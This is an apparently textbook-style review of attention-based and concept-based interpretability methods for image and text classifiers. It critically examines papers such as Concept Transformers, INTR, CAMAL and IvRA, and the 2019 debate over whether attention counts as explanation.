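A contribution map shows where the evidence is but doesn't name it. *Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers* (Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues, 2022) introduces a final layer that does both, using concepts that people choose in advance, such as "black wing" or "curved beak". This layer can replace the last layer of most image classifiers.

The layer uses cross-attention, in which one set of vectors attends to another. Each patch u has a query vector qᵤ, computed from its features. Each concept k has a key vector cₖ, which the model learns in training and which is the same for every image. The attention from patch u to concept k is

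aᵤₖ = exp(qᵤ · cₖ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵤ · cₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The weights add up to 1 over the concepts for each patch, not over the patches as in SAP-ViT. A patch that shows a wing should give most of its attention to wing concepts.

Each concept also has a value vector, which a linear layer turns into one coefficient βₖⱼ for every class j. The coefficient states how strongly concept k counts for class j. With P patches, the class score is

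Sⱼ = (1/P) Σᵤ Σₖ aᵤₖ βₖⱼ = Σₖ γₖ βₖⱼ, where γₖ = (1/P) Σᵤ aᵤₖ

So γₖ is the average attention that the patches give to concept k, and the layer amounts to a logistic regression on these averages. The score splits exactly into contributions from each concept, each patch, or each patch-concept pair.

In the Concept Transformer, the coefficients are the same for all images, so the image can affect the score only through the attention weights. This gives attention a larger role than in SAP-ViT, where the image affects both the weights and the values. Anyone with the Concept Transformer's weights and coefficients can recompute the score. In practice, Rigotti and colleagues use several attention heads, parallel copies of the mechanism with their own weights and coefficients. Their code returns the attention weights averaged over the heads, and these averages are not enough to recover the score.

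Nothing so far makes the concept called "black wing" respond to black wings. For this, Rigotti and colleagues add an auxiliary attention loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ Σᵤₖ (aᵤₖ − hᵤₖ)²

Here hᵤₖ is the attention that patch u should give to concept k according to human annotations, such as the marked position of a bird's wing. The loss grows with the squared difference between actual and desired attention, and setting λ = 0 turns it off. Other auxiliary losses need no annotations. For example, SAP-ViT uses one that rewards concentrating attention on few patches.

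### What "faithful by design" proves

Rigotti and colleagues say that their explanations are faithful by design and plausible by construction. The first claim rests on a short proof. Take a concept k, and let j be the class for which its coefficient is largest. If someone sets γₖ to zero, the score of every class changes by −γₖ times its coefficient, so the score of class j drops relative to all the others. The model's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the probability of class j must fall.

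The proof is correct, but it establishes less than the word "faithful" suggests. Every logistic regression with positive inputs has this property, so even an untrained Concept Transformer with random weights has it. The intervention also leaves averages that no longer add up to 1, which the model cannot produce by itself. If the missing attention were redistributed to the other concepts, the probability of class j could rise, as the score did in the three-patch example.

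Rigotti and colleagues also conclude that γₖ and the probability of class j are positively correlated. But they show only that the probability increases with γₖ when attention to all other concepts stays fixed. Across real images, attention to the other concepts also varies, so the correlation could be negative.

Most importantly, the proof concerns the numbers γₖ, not their names. It would still hold if the "black wing" concept responded to dark foliage behind the bird. Only the auxiliary loss connects the names to the image. It rewards this connection on the training images but cannot guarantee it on new ones, so "plausible by construction" is also an overstatement.

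### How the Concept Transformer performed

Rigotti and colleagues first trained the model to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, with the ten digits as concepts. With 7,000 training images, it reached 99% accuracy with or without the attention loss. With 100 to 500 images, the loss improved accuracy by about five percentage points. The explanations could also show the source of an error. The model classified one 8 as odd because it had given more attention to the concept "9", which the digit somewhat resembled.

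The harder test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 108 concepts. Accuracy was 88.0% with the attention loss and 76.9% without it. (The paper's text gives the gain as 8.2%, but these figures imply 11 points.) Rigotti and colleagues present this as evidence that the explanations improve the classifier, but their baseline is a concept layer that never learned its concepts. An ordinary final layer may do better than that baseline. In *ASCENT-ViT*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2025) trained a plain vision transformer on the same birds and got 82.9%, compared with 84.4% with a concept layer of the same kind. The two papers trained their models differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the benefit over an ordinary classifier is probably much smaller than 11 points.

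The third dataset contained 14,350 pictures of everyday objects, labelled with attributes such as "furry" or "wheel". Raising λ from 0 to 5 cut the error in the concept attention to about a quarter, while accuracy stayed between 60.1% and 61.5%. This is good evidence that the loss shapes attention as intended. It also shows that we can't use accuracy to check whether the concepts have their intended meanings, since the model classified about equally well when they did not.

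To test faithfulness, Rigotti and colleagues started from a blank picture and inserted the patches of each bird photograph one at a time. With the most strongly attended patches first, the model needed 34 patches to recognise half of the images it would eventually recognise, compared with 60 in random order. The attention weights are clearly related to the decision, but random order is a weak baseline, and the paper does not report how Grad-CAM or occlusion would have ranked the same patches.

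ASCENT-ViT keeps the concept layer and the attention loss but adds features computed at several scales, so that small parts such as a beak are easier to find. With a large vision transformer, this raised accuracy on the birds from 86.3% to 87.3%. It also raised the share of annotated pixels that the attention recovered, a measure of plausibility, from 83.6% to 87.2%.

### INTR: a separate attention map for each class

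Annotating 108 concepts on thousands of photographs is expensive. Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis*, avoid the annotations and the auxiliary loss altogether. Their model, INTR, learns one query vector for each class and trains on the classification loss alone. Each class query attends to the patches and produces its own attention weights aᵤⱼ, which add up to 1 over the patches. In the simplest version of the model, the score is

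Sⱼ = Σᵤ aᵤⱼ sᵤ

where sᵤ is a salience value computed from the features of patch u. SAP-ViT has one attention map for all classes and separate values for each. INTR reverses this, with a separate map for each class and the same salience values for all.

Paul and colleagues base their argument for faithfulness on this reversal. Suppose the salience values are 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0, as in the earlier example. A class with attention weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.56, and a class with attention weights 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 scores 1.32. Since the salience values are the same, only attention can account for the difference. Two classes with identical attention maps would have identical scores, so the classification loss favors maps that differ. When the team gave each class its own final weights, which removes this incentive, the maps became less distinct and less consistent between images.

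The argument shows that the maps of different classes must differ for the model to classify well, but not that each map marks the evidence for its class. If two patches have the same salience, attention can move from one to the other without changing the score, and attention to a patch with negative salience lowers the score. Paul and colleagues display only the weights, on the grounds that the attention for a winning class must be on salient patches. Displaying the products aᵤⱼ sᵤ would remove the need for that assumption.

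The formula describes a simplified model with a single attention step. The INTR model that produced the published results has six layers with eight heads each, and its class queries also exchange information with one another in every layer. Its maps come from the last layer, so the formula's exact split does not hold for this model.

INTR was about as accurate as a standard network, ResNet-50, on most of eight datasets. It scored 9 points higher on fish and 12 points lower on the bird photographs that Rigotti and colleagues also used (71.8% against 83.8%). With a much larger image encoder, INTR reached 83.2% on the birds. The evidence on the maps is mainly examples. After the team erased the red patches from a picture of a red-winged blackbird, the model no longer recognised the species. Seven people unfamiliar with the project identified 74.7% of the birds' attributes from INTR's maps and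 42.2% from those of another interpretable model, ProtoPFormer. This is again a result about plausibility.

Paul and colleagues report one numerical comparison with post-hoc methods. They added or deleted patches in the order given by each map and recorded how a ResNet-50 classifier responded, using ResNet-50 even for INTR's maps. INTR scored 0.79 for insertion, where higher is better, and 0.01 for deletion, where lower is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.61 and 0.31. The result suggests that INTR's maps highlight regions that are useful for recognising birds, but only a test on INTR itself could show whether they describe its own decisions.

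### Bounded logit attention: selecting a subset

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every patch in the designs above has some influence, and a heatmap doesn't clearly separate the evidence from the rest of the image. In *Bounded logit attention*, Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2021) train a classifier to select a subset of its features and ignore the others completely. An earlier method, L2X, also selects a subset, but the subset must be the same size for every image. This suits photographs badly, because a dog may fill the frame or occupy one corner.

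Their model starts from a 7 by 7 grid of features and calculates a number gᵤ for each location. Before the softmax, it replaces every positive number with zero:

ℓᵤ = min(gᵤ, 0)
aᵤ = exp(θ ℓᵤ) / Σᵥ exp(θ ℓᵥ)

The constant θ, which is 0.1 in the experiments, controls how sharply the weights differ. All locations with a positive gᵤ now tie for the largest weight. If three locations have the numbers 3, 1 and −40, the bounded numbers are 0, 0 and −40, and the weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. After training, the model keeps the locations where ℓᵤ is exactly zero, gives them equal weight and drops the rest. In this example, it would average the first two locations. The number of selected locations can vary from image to image. Replacing soft weights with a yes-or-no choice changes little because the selected locations already had nearly equal weights.

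Baumhauer and colleagues tested the module on a network whose image features they kept fixed. On 120 dog breeds, accuracy was 83.6% without the module, 82.7% with the best version of it and 77.3% with a version of L2X that also selected from the feature grid. On the 200 bird species, the best version's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the unmodified network's, but its classification loss was considerably higher, so its predicted probabilities were worse.

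In one variant of the experiment, the team froze the whole classifier and trained only the selection module, which made no difference to average accuracy. A user could then let the original classifier make the predictions and show the module's selection beside them. The same selection would be a built-in explanation if the prediction used only the selected features and a post-hoc one if it used all the features.

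In one study, 62 volunteers saw two maps and chose the system whose behavior seemed more reasonable. They chose bounded logit attention in 71% of cases and Grad-CAM in 14%. The volunteers could not know what either model relied on, so this too is evidence only of plausibility.

### What each feature already contains

All these designs make explicit how the last layer combines features. A user can be certain, for example, that the features at a location the model dropped did not enter the average. But Aniraj and colleagues warn that the features that did enter may carry information from anywhere in the image. Baumhauer and colleagues describe their explanations as faithful by construction, which is true of the selected features but not of the image regions at those locations.

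Zhang and colleagues recognise this problem and try to trace the features back to the input. After training the classifier, they train a second network to reconstruct each patch's final features from its original features and a code for the context, meaning what came from elsewhere. They compare this code with the original features of every patch, and the final map highlights the patches that match best. They call the result approximate and do not claim that it recovers the true causes.

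Two details of the method are further reasons for caution. One of its loss terms pulls the context code towards the original features of the same patch, although the code is supposed to represent what came from other patches. The map may therefore show which patches look alike rather than where the information came from. The method also starts from the patches with the largest attention weights, not the largest contributions. In the three-patch example, it would trace patch 1 first, even though Zhang and colleagues point out that the weight alone is not a contribution.

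*The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) shows how far a patch's features can depart from its content. The study took dozens of trained vision transformers and applied each model's final classification step to single patches, as if every patch were the whole image. For a picture of an elephant, one would expect the patches on the elephant to score higher for "elephant" than the background. In most ordinary classifiers, the patches on the object did score higher on more than 90% of images. But the background scored higher on at least 85% of images in four classifiers, and on at least 77% in every model that had learned to match pictures with captions, including the widely used CLIP. The models were still reasonably good classifiers, and nearly all of the ordinary ones were more than 88% accurate.

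Most of these models classify from the class token, so their training did not require the patch scores to make sense. A model that classifies by adding up patch contributions trains those scores directly, so they may make more sense. But Schaffer and colleagues prove that training for accuracy cannot guarantee this for transformers in general. For a simple task, they show that one small transformer can implement the best possible decision rule in infinitely many ways, some of which put the class information in the object's patches and others in the background. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reports a similar failure for concepts. Its method could reconstruct a vision transformer's features from named concepts, but the maps of where those concepts occurred were diffuse, and removing the concepts had almost no effect on the prediction.

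An exact contribution map can be arithmetically correct and still attribute the decision "elephant" to the sky, because the features of one patch can contain information from other patches. Designers can limit these leaks by changing what information the features can access. Aniraj and colleagues' model hides the patches its selector did not choose before the predictor computes any features. Attri-Net and B-cos networks calculate the score from pixel-level maps. BagNet, an older design, classifies small regions of the image separately and adds up the results, so nothing outside a region can affect its contribution. However, this prevents BagNet from using evidence that depends on how distant regions relate, such as a difference between the left and right lung.

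## What do auxiliary attention losses do during training?

Building attention into the decision does not determine which attention map the model learns. If a metal token and a cloudy lung predict pneumonia equally well in the training data, the classification loss is equally low whichever of them the model attends to. Designers add an auxiliary attention loss to favour one of these solutions:

total loss = classification loss + λ × attention loss

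At each training step, the network classifies a batch of images, and the training program computes the maps and both losses. The program then adjusts every network weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss. If the two losses conflict, λ determines how much the classification loss can increase to improve the map. The attention loss must be differentiable so the program can calculate how each weight affects it. The trained model doesn't use the attention loss to make predictions.

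Designers might choose a loss to make the map match marked evidence, be concentrated or varied, agree with another map, or score well on a test of explanations. Many of these losses act on the Grad-CAM map of a standard network instead of on attention weights.

### Agreement with marked evidence

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had people mark the pixels that should not matter and penalised the network for being sensitive to them:

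attention loss = Σᵢ ( mᵢ × ∂/∂xᵢ Σⱼ log pⱼ )²

Here mᵢ is 1 for a pixel marked as irrelevant and 0 for any other, and pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. The loss does not reward large gradients on the relevant pixels, because a confident classifier can have small gradients even on real evidence. In one test, each training image of a handwritten digit had a grey square in a corner, and the shade of the square indicated the digit. The shades were random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 55% of these correctly, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested on digits without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant closed this gap.

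Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tell Me Where to Look*, applied the idea to Grad-CAM maps. Their guided attention inference networks (GAIN) can use a squared difference between the map and a person's mask, as the Concept Transformer later did for its concepts. They also have a loss that needs no mask. It blanks out the highlighted region, runs the network again and penalises whatever score the correct class still gets:

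attention loss = S(image without the highlighted region)

This loss is low only if the map covers everything the network could use to recognise the object, so a map that marks only a dog's face will tend to spread to the dog's body. The blanking uses a smooth threshold, because a hard cut-off would have no gradient.

In Li and colleagues' training photographs, boats usually appear on water. To test whether this misled the network, they collected 50 pictures of boats without water and 50 of water without boats. An ordinary network classified 36% of them correctly and predicted a boat in 70% of the pictures that showed only water. Training with the attention loss but no masks raised overall accuracy to 55%, but accuracy on boats without water rose only from 42% to 48%, probably because an attention map that must cover everything useful for classification also covers the water. Adding masks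 for only nine boat pictures raised overall accuracy to 66%, and using 78 masks raised it to 84%. The test is small, but it is better evidence about the network than a tidier attention map would be.

### How CAMAL scores a map

Many datasets now include segmentation masks, which mark the exact pixels that belong to an object. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, use these masks to train standard networks. Their "attention" is a Grad-CAM map for the correct class, with a heat between 0 and 1 in each cell. The loss compares two averages:

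α = mean heat inside the mask
β = mean heat outside the mask
attention loss = β − α

(This α is unrelated to Grad-CAM's feature weights αₖ.) Suppose a map has four cells with heat 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first two lie on a dog. Then α is 0.55, β is 0.25 and the loss is −0.30. Training can lower the loss by raising the heat in the second cell or reducing it in the third. The minimum is −1, which requires a heat of 1 in every cell on the dog and 0 in every other cell.

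Some earlier losses penalised only the heat outside the mask. A map with no heat would minimise such a loss, whereas CAMAL's loss would rise from −0.30 to 0. Hundal and colleagues tested this with gradually shrinking copies of the mask as simulated maps. CAMAL's loss rose almost exactly in step with the shrinkage, while the outside-only loss did not change.

Because α is an average over the whole mask, the loss also rewards heat on parts of the object that may not matter. If a dog's face is enough to identify its breed, a faithful map might mark only the face, but CAMAL's loss pushes heat onto the tail too. Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about this, and they side with those who want a classifier to use the whole object.

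### Why gradient-based maps need an extra pass

The attention weights of a built-in design are available as soon as the network has classified an image. A Grad-CAM map takes longer because it is computed from gradients of the class score, so training needs one backward pass to obtain the map and another to update the network's weights. Computing the maps one at a time would require a separate backward pass for each of the 32 images in a batch.

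Hundal and colleagues avoid this by adding up the correct-class scores of all the images and differentiating the sum. If A₁ stands for the features of the first image, then

∂(S₁ + S₂ + … + S₃₂)/∂A₁ = ∂S₁/∂A₁

The other 31 scores drop out because they do not depend on the first image's features. The same holds for every image, so one pass gives the same 32 maps as separate passes would. The proof assumes the images in a batch do not affect one another. Batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages over the batch, would break this assumption if it came between the features and the score.

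Even so, the extra pass lengthens training. With CAMAL, training took 0.2% to 5% longer for ResNet-18 and 30% to 73% longer for the five other networks. Predictions take no longer.

### What CAMAL changed

Hundal and colleagues trained six networks, including ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), on breast ultrasound scans and images of 37 cat and dog breeds and 102 kinds of flowers. They used ten-fold cross-validation, training ten times and testing each time on a different tenth of the images. They compared CAMAL both with the same networks trained without an attention loss and with networks whose target regions came from CLIP instead of masks. CLIP's regions were often fragmented or on the background.

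They measured overlap by taking the part of each map with heat above 0.7 and dividing the area it shared with the mask by the total area covered by either. The ranges below are for the six networks.

| Dataset | No attention loss | CLIP-guided | CAMAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 2–14% | 2–3% | 34–44% |
| Cats and dogs | 4–11% | 3–5% | 67–80% |
| Flowers | 2–10% | 5–13% | 69–81% |

The differences in overlap are very large, but the loss rewards something close to overlap, so they mainly show that the training worked. They do not show that the ordinary networks focused on the wrong parts of the image. For example, a map that marks only a dog's face lies entirely on the dog, but if the face makes up a tenth of the dog, the overlap is just 10%.

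Hundal and colleagues tested faithfulness by deletion and insertion, as in the comparison of INTR with Grad-CAM. They removed or restored pixels from the hottest on the map to the coldest and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell or rose. Compared with the CLIP-guided networks, CAMAL had 39% less area under the deletion curve and 35.3% more under the insertion curve. The paper's headline claim of a gain of over 35% is based on these figures. Compared with networks that had no attention loss, the improvements were only 13.6% and 6.4%. Together, these results suggest that CLIP guidance made the maps less faithful than no guidance at all, which makes it an easy baseline to beat.

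Mean accuracy was higher with CAMAL than without an attention loss in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset. Some gains were large, such as the ViT's rise from 70.3% to 82.3% on ultrasound scans. But the ViT's accuracy on the pets dataset fell from 86.6% to 84.0% with CAMAL. That drop may be partly due to chance, since the same method with the same settings reached 85.5% in another set of runs. The significance tests were one-sided, so they could confirm gains but not drops.

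The accuracy gains probably do not come from better maps. The CLIP-guided networks' maps hardly overlapped the objects, yet CAMAL was more accurate than these networks in only half of the combinations. Hundal and colleagues conclude that an attention loss seems to help accuracy regardless of where the target regions come from. They also trained programs to play four scenarios of a shooting game. CAMAL improved the overlap in these scenarios but did not significantly raise the programs' scores.

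CAMAL's classifiers are still standard networks with post-hoc maps, so the attention loss can affect their decisions only through the weights that the map and the classification score share.

### Sparse or varied attention

Other losses need no masks because they reward only the shape of the map. Zhang and colleagues train SAP-ViT with the entropy of its attention weights:

attention loss = −Σᵤ aᵤ log aᵤ

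For four patches, equal weights give an entropy of 1.39. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.94, and a single patch with all the attention gives 0. Low entropy helps make the maps easier to read, which is what Zhang and colleagues want. But the entropy does not depend on which patch gets the attention, so it is also 0 if all of it goes to the metal token. Concentrated attention also does not mean that the decision uses less of the image, since earlier layers can collect information from the whole image into one patch's features.

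*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) identifies a weakness in a simpler penalty, the sum of a mask's values. If these values do not have to add up to 1, the network can lower the penalty by dimming the whole mask evenly, without making it more selective. The paper's method instead penalises the difference between the mask's values and a chosen distribution. Softmax weights avoid the problem because they always add up to 1.

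A transformer with several attention heads can also waste them if they all attend to the same patches. *CARE* (2026), a method for distinguishing very similar categories, therefore penalises similarity between heads:

attention loss = average of cos(aʳ, aˢ) over all pairs of different heads r and s

The cosine is 1 if two heads distribute their attention identically and 0 if they attend to no patches in common. CARE adds an entropy loss for the heads that respond most strongly to the correct class. The two losses encourage each head to concentrate on a small region and different heads to attend to different regions, such as a bird's beak and its wing. Both losses would be just as low if some of the heads attended to separate pieces of sky.

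### Agreement between two maps

Some losses compare two maps from the same model. Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, for example, rewards a classifier if the map for a cropped picture matches the same crop of the original map. IA-ViT, the model in *Interpretability-Aware Vision Transformer*, compares its two branches, the predictor and the interpreter, which share a stack of transformer layers. The predictor classifies from the class token, while the interpreter applies one more attention step to the patch features and makes its own prediction. Apart from an overall scale, the training objective is

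total loss = classification loss + λ × (imitation loss + matching loss)

The imitation loss is the cross-entropy between the class probabilities of the two branches, after smoothing, so the interpreter learns the predictor's wrong answers too. The matching loss compares the interpreter's attention maps with the class token's attention in the last shared layer:

matching loss = √( K(I, I) + K(E, E) − 2K(I, E) )

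I is the set of the interpreter's maps for a batch of images, E is the set of maps from the shared layers, and K is the average similarity over all pairs of maps from the two sets. The matching loss is zero when the two sets have the same distribution, even if the two maps for each image differ. If the interpreter swapped its maps for a cat and a dog in the same batch, this loss would not change. Only the imitation loss compares the branches image by image, and it compares their answers rather than their maps.

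Across four datasets, IA-ViT's accuracy was on average 1.16% lower than an ordinary vision transformer's. The tasks were easy, so this loss is large relative to the original error rate. On pictures of cats and dogs, for example, the error rate rose from 0.28% to 1.18%. The interpreter also imitates the predictor imperfectly. On STL10, a set of photographs in ten categories, the predictor was right on 97.7% of the images and the interpreter on 95.4%. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 2.3% of the images, and for these the map explains an answer that the model did not give.

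IA-ViT's maps did better than two post-hoc methods in deletion and insertion tests on all four datasets. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, IA-ViT scored 0.25 for deletion and 0.71 for insertion, while the best post-hoc scores were 0.30 and 0.61. But the post-hoc maps explained the ordinary transformer, so some of the gap may come from how the two models react to missing pixels rather than from the quality of the maps.

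### Training on the tests themselves

If deletion tests measure faithfulness, designers can also train a model to pass them. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024), in *IvRA*, did this for language models. IvRA uses learned weights to combine the attention from all layers and heads into one score per word. Two of its losses concern the highest-scoring words. Let p(x) be the model's probability for its own answer, given the whole text x:

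comprehensiveness loss = max(0, 1 − log[ p(x) / p(x without the top words) ])
sufficiency loss = max(0, 0.1 + log[ p(x) / p(top words only) ])

Suppose the model is 90% confident that a film review is positive. If removing the top words lowers its confidence to 60%, the comprehensiveness loss is 0.59. If its confidence falls to 30%, the loss is zero. The sufficiency loss is low if the top words alone keep the model confident.

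A third loss, for simulatability, trains the scores to help a second model predict the first model's answers. A fourth, for consistency, penalises the model for producing different scores for two texts that it represents similarly.

Xie and colleagues trained a separate IvRA model for each criterion. On film reviews, IvRA reached a comprehensiveness of 0.32, while the best post-hoc method, integrated gradients, reached 0.15 on an ordinary model. For sufficiency, where lower is better, IvRA's best version scored 0.04 and LIME scored 0.13. A model would be expected to do well on the criterion it was trained for, and no single model achieved all of these results. A model trained with several losses combined did worse on each criterion than a model trained for that criterion alone.

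The losses also changed the predictions. This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for film reviews, for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and for answering questions about a text:

| Loss used in training | Reviews | Inference | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Simulatability | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Comprehensiveness | −2.3 | −3.7 | −1.9 |
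| Consistency | −7.8 | −6.5 | −10.4 |
| All four | −3.6 | −2.7 | −6.8 |

Xie and colleagues report that the auxiliary losses generally have a minor effect on accuracy, except for the consistency loss. The sufficiency loss probably does little harm to accuracy because finding a few decisive words also helps with classification.

A model can lower the comprehensiveness loss in several ways. The scores can shift to the words the model already uses, or the model can come to rely on the words with high scores. Both would make the explanation more faithful. But the model could also learn to lose confidence whenever words are missing, regardless of which ones. The sufficiency loss discourages this by rewarding confidence when most of the text is gone, which is a reason to combine the two losses despite the lower scores.

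### Choosing λ

The value of λ means little by itself because attention losses have different scales. Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most experiments, Li and colleagues used 10 for the comparison with masks, and Hundal and colleagues used 1 throughout. With CAMAL's loss and a λ of 1, an increase of 0.1 in the mean heat inside the mask offsets an increase of 0.1 in the cross-entropy, which is what happens when the probability of the correct class falls from 0.90 to about 0.81.

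In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained 224 DenseNet-121 classifiers to detect seven conditions on chest X-rays, using boxes that radiologists had drawn around the abnormalities. The explanation loss was the share of the hottest half of the Grad-CAM map that lay outside the boxes. They tested seven versions of this loss and a baseline without it, with λ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

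As λ increased, median accuracy stayed about the same, but the mean fell slightly and the results varied more. A strong loss therefore seems to harm some classifiers while leaving most unaffected, and this could easily go unnoticed in a single training run. The maps became more concentrated, with more of their total heat inside the boxes, but they missed more boxes entirely. Faruqui and Dubey suggest choosing λ according to clinical needs. A small value would suit doctors who want every suspicious area marked, and a large one those who want little heat on healthy tissue.

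The study is a weak guide to exact values for two reasons. The share of the hottest half inside the boxes fell as λ rose, even though the loss rewards increasing it. The published formula also counts cells after a hard cut-off, which provides no gradient, so the team must have trained the networks with a somewhat different loss.

The comparison of the seven versions has a similar problem. The versions differ in the quantity that Grad-CAM differentiates, such as the difference between the "disease" and "no disease" scores, or the square of that difference. Faruqui and Dubey found that the squared difference gave the most consistent maps. But six of the seven quantities depend only on the score difference, so their gradients for a given image differ only by a constant factor, and rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 removes any positive factor. All six should therefore produce the same map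 whenever the classifier favours "disease". The reported differences between these six must come from the other images, from rounding or from chance.

Developers usually set a number like λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out images. Ross and colleagues warn that this can fail when the held-out images contain the same shortcut as the training images. A network that reads the grey squares does very well on new digits with the same squares, so developers would choose a λ too small to stop it. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the two terms of the total loss are about equal in size. In their experiments, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ made the explanation term outweigh the classification loss, and the network guessed at random.

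## Can attention look right while the decision rests on something else?

A classifier's evidence may come from somewhere other than the regions its attention map highlights, even if an auxiliary loss has moved that map onto the lungs and an exact split into contributions shows what the last layer did with each patch's features. Researchers in language processing debated this problem in 2019, before most of the attention-based image classifiers described so far existed.

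The classifiers in that dispute were small. In one that judged film reviews, for example, a recurrent network read the words once forwards and once backwards and computed a list of features for each word. An attention layer and a linear layer then turned these lists into the probability that the review was positive, as in the X-ray classifier with attention. Many papers showed the attention weights as a heatmap over the words and presented the brightest words as the reason for the prediction.

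### The evidence against attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether the words with the most attention are responsible for the output. If they are, attention should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving attention to other words should change the prediction.

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention agrees with the gradient and with the effect of leaving out each word. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. For film reviews, attention and the gradient had an average correlation of about 0.44. For a network that sorted newsgroup posts, the average was only 0.07 for baseball posts and 0.21 for hockey posts. When they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word by itself, these correlations rose to about 0.67 for the reviews and above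 0.7 for the posts.

A low correlation does not prove that attention is the inaccurate measure. Krishna and colleagues found that post-hoc methods often disagree with one another, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not the ground truth. But the gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than with attention. The contrast between the two kinds of network is more informative, because it suggests that the mismatch comes from the features that attention combines.

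Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights of trained models. They shuffled the weights for each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the output barely changed, even when one word had received most of the attention. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. The search often found weights almost as different as mathematically possible. In one scathing review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was". The model gave the review a 1% chance of being positive with both sets of weights.

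In hospital notes about patients with diabetes, however, shuffling the attention weights often changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words determine the label and the model needs to attend to them.

The score is a weighted average of the words' values, so the attention weights matter little when those values are similar. If three words have values of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, every possible set of weights gives a score between 1.9 and 2.1. This can happen when the recurrent network has already spread the information that determines the classification across the features of every word. The attention map then shows which words got the most weight, even though the weighting barely changes the score.

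Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard. They tested only whether attention correctly ranks the features entering the attention layer by importance, without tracing those features back to the original words. They set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and ran the final layer again. The models sorted questions by topic or predicted the ratings in film, product and business reviews.

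Attention did contain some information about which sentences mattered. In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the most attention changed the decision for 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, compared with 2% to 5% for a random sentence. But in at least 85% of texts, removing the sentence with the most attention did not change the decision, although most of these models attended to ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because texts repeat information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

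They also removed items one after another, starting with the most important, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order but did worse than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model that mixed information between words, the texts where the gradient needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often did slightly better still. With a linear final layer, this product is close to a patch's or word's contribution measured against the other classes, so the result favours displaying contributions rather than weights.

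The number of words that had to be removed to change the decision depended heavily on the part of the network before the attention layer. With a recurrent network, the decision often stayed the same until a large share of the words had been removed. It changed sooner when each word's features were computed only from the word and its close neighbours, and much sooner when they were computed from the word alone. In that last case, ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. This supports the explanation that recurrent networks spread the evidence for a class over many words.

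### The reply, and what counts as an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and chose new weights for each text, so they had not shown that any single model would produce such maps. A second map also does not prove the first one false, because in Wiegreffe and Pinter's view attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". An average film review in the data has 179 words, and a model can combine 179 numbers into the same total in many ways.

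They proposed four tests and ran them on recurrent networks. In one, they retrained each model with equal attention weights for all words. On two sets of news texts, the F1 score, an accuracy measure, fell by less than 0.01, so attention barely affected performance and these datasets could not settle the dispute. On the diabetes notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In another test, they trained eight copies of a model from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, attention already varied widely between copies, which makes the extreme alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for this group less remarkable.

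One test used attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help the network. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
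| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |

The recurrent network's attention weights were the best guide for the simple network on all four datasets, so they are not arbitrary. They may still not describe the recurrent network's own decision, because the test measures how useful they are to a different model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed that training can produce models with misleading attention and nearly unchanged predictions, although such attention was usually a poor guide for the simple network.

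Part of the dispute is about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace mean an account of which inputs are responsible for the output, and they expect very different accounts to go with different outputs. Serrano and Smith mean a ranking by importance, in which the top items should be enough to account for the decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that if an explanation only has to be plausible, there can be several, and people have to judge their quality. If it has to be faithful, they find the demand for uniqueness reasonable but want researchers to test it with attention that a trained model produces. The two sides are closer on faithfulness than their titles suggest, since Wiegreffe and Pinter write that their own results should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one true account of a model.

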